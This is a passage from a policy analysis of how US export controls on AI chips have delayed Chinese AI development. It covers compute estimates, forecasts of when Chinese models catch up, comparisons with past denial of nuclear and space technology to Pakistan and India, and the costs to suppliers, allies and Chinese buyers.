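China's purchases before the controls allow a rough estimate for total computing power. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies bought about 63,000 H100-equivalents in the two years before October 2022, mostly as A100s, and about 155,000 in the following year, as A800s and H800s. Their yearly purchases grew about fivefold, almost as fast as world sales, and made up roughly 15% to 20% of Nvidia's estimated output.

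If China had kept that share in 2024 and 2025, it would have had 2.1 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of imported chips by the end of 2025. Whether this would have been an improvement depends on what else Chinese companies would have used:

- If the imports had replaced all rented, smuggled and Chinese chips, the total would have been no higher than the actual 2.8 million, and there was no delay.
- If Chinese companies had still rented as much abroad and bought as many Chinese chips, the total would have been up to 4.7 million. With growth of 3.3-fold a year, the controls then delayed China by about five months.

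The truth is probably somewhere in between. The estimate is rough because some purchases in 2023 may have been stockpiling, and because it ignores how inconvenient it is to use scattered, smuggled or rented chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do large training runs on rented chips, because the chips are far away. That seems wrong, since the chips exchange most of their data inside the data centre.

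The delay has probably grown in 2026. A 15% to 20% share of Nvidia's output would have given China 3.5 to 4.6 million H100-equivalents this year, more than its entire supply at the end of 2025. Huawei is making fewer than a million, and the United States began restricting large-scale renting in November. But Beijing's resistance to Nvidia's chips caused some of the shortfall.

In 2024 the pseudonymous writer gwern suggested that lifting the sanctions would have made little overall difference to Chinese AI. He attributed the low prices of some advanced chips in China mostly to weak demand. That argument is harder to make in 2026, when Huawei cannot fill its orders and has raised its prices.

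There is now some direct evidence that denial delays Chinese AI models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One of the article's anonymous sources said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had helped delay the model, and that the new rule on renting could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

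AI companies often miss their planned dates even without US restrictions, but these reports do suggest that Chinese developers have been relying on rented chips and distillation to stay close. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what China produces at home and what it gets from the United States, including through chip smuggling and distillation. They ask how China would progress if American companies slowed down. This can't be inferred from the observed lag, because slower American progress would also give Chinese developers less to learn from.

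### Forecasts of when China will catch up

Forecasters mostly agree about chips and disagree about models.

| Gap | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory speed per chip | Possibly closed by the next generation | Blablová and Rahman, 2025 |
| Chip performance | Three to four years until at least 2030 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Models, Epoch AI's index | Never closed on current trends | scaling01, 2026 |
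| Models, Artificial Analysis index | Closed in late 2027 | scaling01, 2026 |

Blablová and Rahman suggested that Chinese chips might catch up in memory speed because they were improving faster each year, but warned that controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could hinder this. Chinese chips have not caught up, as Huawei's 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and Nvidia's new Rubin chip moves 22.

Estimates of China's progress in AI models have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) said that China would probably match American models in 2025, while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. It was right about computing power, but Chinese models ended the year behind on Epoch AI's index. Fortune (2024) reported Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that China was at least two years behind in generative AI, but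 the largest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months.

The two forecasts by scaling01 apply the same method to different indexes, and they show how unreliable extrapolated dates are. His forward-looking estimate is more useful. Based on the overall Chinese trend, he expects a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview by about March 2027, 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. He made that forecast before the rule on renting, so the date could be too early.

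### The three countries compared

The estimates for Pakistan and India are mostly delays, because the two countries' goals were fixed enough to have a completion date. Most of the estimates for China are lags, and a long lag in this table does not mean that denial worked better against China.

| Case | Measure | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: uranium enrichment | Delay | Several months to about two years | Low to moderate |
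| Pakistan: first bomb | Delay | None to two years | Low |
| India: first nuclear test | Delay | None, since the main denials came later | High |
| India: heavy-water reactors | Delay | Probably some years, mixed with domestic problems | Low |
| India: cryogenic engine | Delay | At most about 13 years | Moderate |
| India: supercomputer | Delay | Three or four years for suitable work | Moderate |
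| China: arithmetic per chip | Lag | Four to six years | High |
| China: Huawei's yearly output | Lag | About three years | Moderate |
| China: usable computing power | Lag | About a year and a half | Low |
| China: usable computing power, to the end of 2025 | Delay | None to about five months | Low |
| China: AI models | Lag | About four to eight months | Moderate |
| China: AI models | Delay | Unknown | None |

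## What denial costs those who impose it and those who face it

Whatever delay the United States has imposed on Chinese AI has come with losses on both sides. American suppliers lost sales, Washington used up some of its influence over Chinese buyers, and Beijing retaliated against American and allied companies. Chinese developers paid more for slower computing.

### Suppliers' lost sales

When Washington began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company had already committed to buying chips and parts that it could not easily sell elsewhere. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for them. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Without the rule, the H20 would have brought in about 15% of the company's revenue. Adding the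 charge to the $10.5 billion of lost sales would double-count some of the chips, because Nvidia had expected those sales to pay for them.

Nvidia's chip sales to China did not recover after Washington eased its restrictions. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) reported about $60 million in revenue from H20s sold under the August 2025 licences and none yet from H200s. Each H200 must go through the United States for inspection, which adds a 25% tariff that Nvidia may be unable to pass on to the buyer. In November 2026 the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

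If China still accounted for 15% of sales, Nvidia would have earned about $20 billion more in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because Nvidia loses little when an American customer buys a chip that a Chinese customer would have bought, and McGuire noted in late 2025 that the company could barely keep up with American demand. Beijing's resistance to imports caused part of the loss.

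Makers of chipmaking machines, such as ASML and Besi, could also lose substantial sales in China. The American toolmaker Lam Research warned in October 2022 that the new controls would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, more than a tenth of its annual sales. But Chinese factories bought machines early to get ahead of later rules, which temporarily raised toolmakers' sales. Some of the loss may therefore appear only years after a rule takes effect.

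Crosignani and colleagues measured the cost to American suppliers across many industries. They compared companies that sold to Chinese customers the US government had just restricted with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more, an average loss of $857 million in market value and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to the other companies, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. The suppliers also dropped some unrestricted Chinese customers, probably because they feared these would pass goods on to restricted ones. In the three years after a restriction, they did not find replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries.

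The $130 billion reflects investors' expectations of future profits and covers many separate restrictions, so it is not a yearly cost. Most of the data come from before the AI boom, when a chip company that lost a Chinese customer had fewer buyers elsewhere.

### Whether lost sales reduce research

CSIS describes a possible "death spiral", in which lower sales leave less money for research, and weaker products then reduce sales further. China bought 31.4% of the world's chips in 2022, and American companies had 53.4% of that market, so their sales in China were about 17% of global chip sales. The controls cover only some of these chips. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, models a hypothetical complete break between US chip companies and China.

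Nvidia's accounts show no such spiral. Its research spending rose 43% to $18.5 billion in the fiscal year of the H20 ban. Research fell from 9.9% to 8.6% of revenue because revenue grew even faster. Nvidia also spent $40.4 billion on share buybacks that year, so a shortage of cash was not holding back its research. Even if Nvidia had spent a fixed 8.6% of sales on research, losing $10.5 billion of sales would have reduced its research budget by about $0.9 billion, far less than the $5.6 billion by which the budget grew. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's reported operating expenses, which are mostly research, were 57% higher than a year earlier.

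CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looks at 30 leading chip companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls increased their research spending by 68% over the next two years, compared with 27% for the others. This doesn't mean that the controls helped, because the affected companies were the ones selling to AI data centres and so gained most from the AI boom.

The study's 2019 comparison is more informative because it predates the boom. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei, affected and unaffected companies both increased their research spending by about 30%. Large chip companies seem able to lose some Chinese customers without cutting research, at least while their other markets are growing. Such losses could still lead a smaller toolmaker to cut research, or the whole industry if spending on AI fell sharply.

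### Whether selling older chips keeps China dependent

A supplier can threaten to cut off a buyer only while the buyer needs its product. Suppose a Chinese company can do 100 units of work with imported chips and 30 with local ones. A cut-off would reduce its output by 70 units. If the loss of imports brings the local chip manufacturer enough customers and experience to raise the 30 units to 60, a later threat to cut off imports would put only 40 units at risk.

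Jensen Huang made a version of this argument for selling to China while he was Nvidia's chief executive. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that he has since left the post. Huang described AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and argued that American policy sacrifices the chip layer to protect the model layer, although China has enough energy, talent and computing power to build good models anyway. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* largely accepts this reasoning. It argues that developers who use Nvidia's CUDA software keep Nvidia strong, whereas denial starts a cycle of substitution that the United States cannot easily reverse. Nvidia likewise says in its annual report that its exclusion from China has helped rivals build the developer and customer bases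 to challenge it worldwide.

McGuire replies, in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China needs the computing power much more than Huawei needs the customers. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would let each company build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote. Chinese cloud companies could also start to compete with American ones abroad. Three million H200s would have over three times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

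The disagreement depends partly on whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to China's total supply. In 2026 Huawei cannot fill its orders, so most H200s would have added to the total, as McGuire expects. If Chinese factories can one day make more chips than local customers want, imports would take sales from Huawei, and Huang's argument would be stronger. It is already stronger for software, because developers who stay with CUDA do not help improve Huawei's CANN.

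China's dependence also gives the United States less control over the chips China buys than over those Chinese developers rent. Once China has imported an H200, the United States cannot easily take it back and can threaten only future deliveries, whereas it can cut off access to rented chips within weeks. The rental rule of November 2026 uses that power, but once Chinese developers lose their rented chips, the United States will have little left to threaten them with.

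Beijing has behaved as if it were less dependent on American chips than McGuire thought. In December 2025 he called its refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing still resisted. It may have been holding out for the newer Blackwell chips, but the simpler explanation is that officials were willing to accept a shortage to build up domestic suppliers. The United States therefore probably has more leverage over individual Chinese AI companies than over their government.

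The United States has also lost some information by selling less to China. CSIS reports that American and allied companies are now less able to follow what China's chip industry is doing.

### Retaliation and disputes with allies

China can refuse exports too. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

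China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over rare earths, a group of metals needed for the powerful magnets in electric motors. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. China was responding mainly to American tariffs, so the chip controls account for at most part of the disruption.

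The link to technology controls was clearer that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of them, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, each government suspended its new rule for a year. China had used rare earths to get an American technology control suspended. Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, had expected the ownership rule to cost it about $600 million in the following fiscal year.

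Restricting rare-earth exports has the same weakness as American chip denial, because it gives buyers a reason to develop other sources. After China restricted shipments during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan invested in other suppliers and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer.

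Chinese regulators have also faulted Nvidia for complying with American law. US controls barred the company from selling its full-strength chips to China, so it sold weaker ones that the controls allowed. In September 2025 the regulators made a preliminary finding that this treated Chinese customers unfairly and broke the conditions under which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

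American controls also caused disputes with allies. Crosignani and colleagues point out that restricted Chinese companies bought more from ASML while American toolmakers could not sell to them. Washington then pressed the Dutch government to stop these sales, which American rules had helped bring about. The Dutch government wanted to make the decision itself. In September 2024 it began requiring Dutch licences for two older models of ASML's immersion machines, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

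Japan had to consider its carmakers as well as its toolmakers. According to Bloomberg, Toyota privately warned Japanese officials in 2024 that China might respond to further chip controls by cutting off critical minerals. The proposed MATCH Act would add to this pressure.

The Netherlands had a more damaging dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based there that makes simple chips for cars. American officials had warned that the ownership rule of September 2025 would cover Nexperia. The day after BIS announced the rule, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over major company decisions, citing concerns about Nexperia's management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, where the company packages most of its chips, and Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

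Denial also affects countries outside the dispute. Takshashila notes that the Biden administration's worldwide rule, since abandoned, would have limited India to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027. It wants India to secure better guarantees of American supply but also to support software that works on several makers' chips. A supplier that often changes its rules gives even friendly customers a reason to look elsewhere. In November 2026, Asian data centres were seeking American tenants to replace Chinese ones. The Business Times cited an index in which the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. The rental rule is a plausible cause, though such a small change could have others.

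### What Chinese companies pay

Chinese buyers get less computing for their money. Nvidia's B300 offers about 5.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT after Huawei's reported price increase. The gap in memory speed is much smaller, so the extra cost depends on how a company uses its chips.

Ascends also need more electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's GB200s, while doing only 1.7 times as much arithmetic. It therefore uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $600 a year for each Ascend, which is little compared with a chip price of $20,000 or more. Extra electricity cannot replace chips that Huawei is unable to make, but its low cost helps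 explain why Takshashila thinks Chinese companies can use abundant energy to make up for weaker chips.

The cost of duplicated investment is harder to estimate. Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan on research in 2025, or 22% of its revenue, two and a half times the share Nvidia spent. Much of this went to phones, telecom networks and other products, and some of the rest would have been worthwhile under free trade. But Huawei also had to develop toolmakers, design software and an alternative to CUDA, although foreign equivalents already existed. Chinese taxpayers cover part of the cost through subsidies, just as Indian electricity users paid for some of the delays in their country's reactors.

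Product delays may harm AI developers more than any other effect of denial. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects losing its overseas Nvidia chips would double the time between its major releases, from six months to a year. Moonshot could put more improvements into each release, however, so its technical progress need not slow by half. The estimate comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the November rule still allows licensed and small-scale use.

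Moonshot may be unusually exposed. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that an American official accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips and copying from American models to build Kimi K3. Huang disputed the accusation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also names DeepSeek among the developers facing delays. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model it released in November. Safeguards against distillation caused part of that delay, so the chip controls don't account for all of it.

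### The cost of a year's delay

One way to compare policies is to divide the cost to the denying side by the delay it bought:

Cost per year of delay = total cost ÷ years of delay

If a policy costs $20 billion, each year of delay costs $10 billion if the policy sets the target country back two years, $48 billion if it does so by five months, and $240 billion if by one month. If the policy causes no delay, there is no cost per year to calculate. The plausible delay to China's usable computing power up to the end of 2025 ranges from nothing to about five months, so even a precise figure for lost sales would not give a useful cost per year. Takshashila guesses that the controls delayed China's leading-edge chipmaking by two to three years. That would make the cost per year of delay far lower, but for a different capability.

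Analysts need to measure the cost of denial and the delay it causes against the same counterfactual. An analyst who blames Washington for all of Nvidia's lost H200 sales must also credit it with all of the resulting shortage in China, although Beijing caused much of both. The target's costs do not automatically benefit the country imposing denial. More expensive chips in China help the United States only if they reduce something it fears, such as China's ability to develop better weapons.

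A year of delay is valuable only if the denying government, or someone it wants to protect, uses the time well. American governments have a mixed record of doing so.

| Denial | Intended use of the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, from 1978 | Persuade Pakistan to stop | Washington put the war in Afghanistan first |
| India, from 1974 | Get all nuclear facilities inspected | India opened eight more reactors in return for the 2008 agreement |
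| China, from 2022 | Keep the largest possible lead in AI | American companies invested heavily, but Washington later licensed stronger chips |
| China, from 2022 | Rebuild American chipmaking | Washington subsidized factories but withdrew money from a research centre |

RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls work only if they slow China significantly and the United States uses the time to strengthen its technology, and that American policy has failed on both counts. That judgement is too harsh on investment, since McGuire found that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. But the American companies were also competing with one another and would have spent much of this money without any controls.

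The US government's own record is weaker. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 authorized $280 billion for research and manufacturing, including about $52 billion for the chip industry, and TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024. CSIS called export controls a "short-term palliative" unless the country invested more at home, and considered a new national semiconductor research centre crucial to that effort. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion intended for the organization running the centre.

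Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead had no end date, so it gave officials no particular task to finish before China caught up. Securing software is a more definite goal. Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos model, which is very good at hacking, while American companies patched their software. Takshashila objects that every country running that software is exposed, whoever trained the model, and that the lesson concerns defence more than chip exports. But delaying China's progress gives defenders more time to install the patches. If a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview around March 2027, as scaling01 forecast, the lead will have helped only the companies that have fixed their systems by then.
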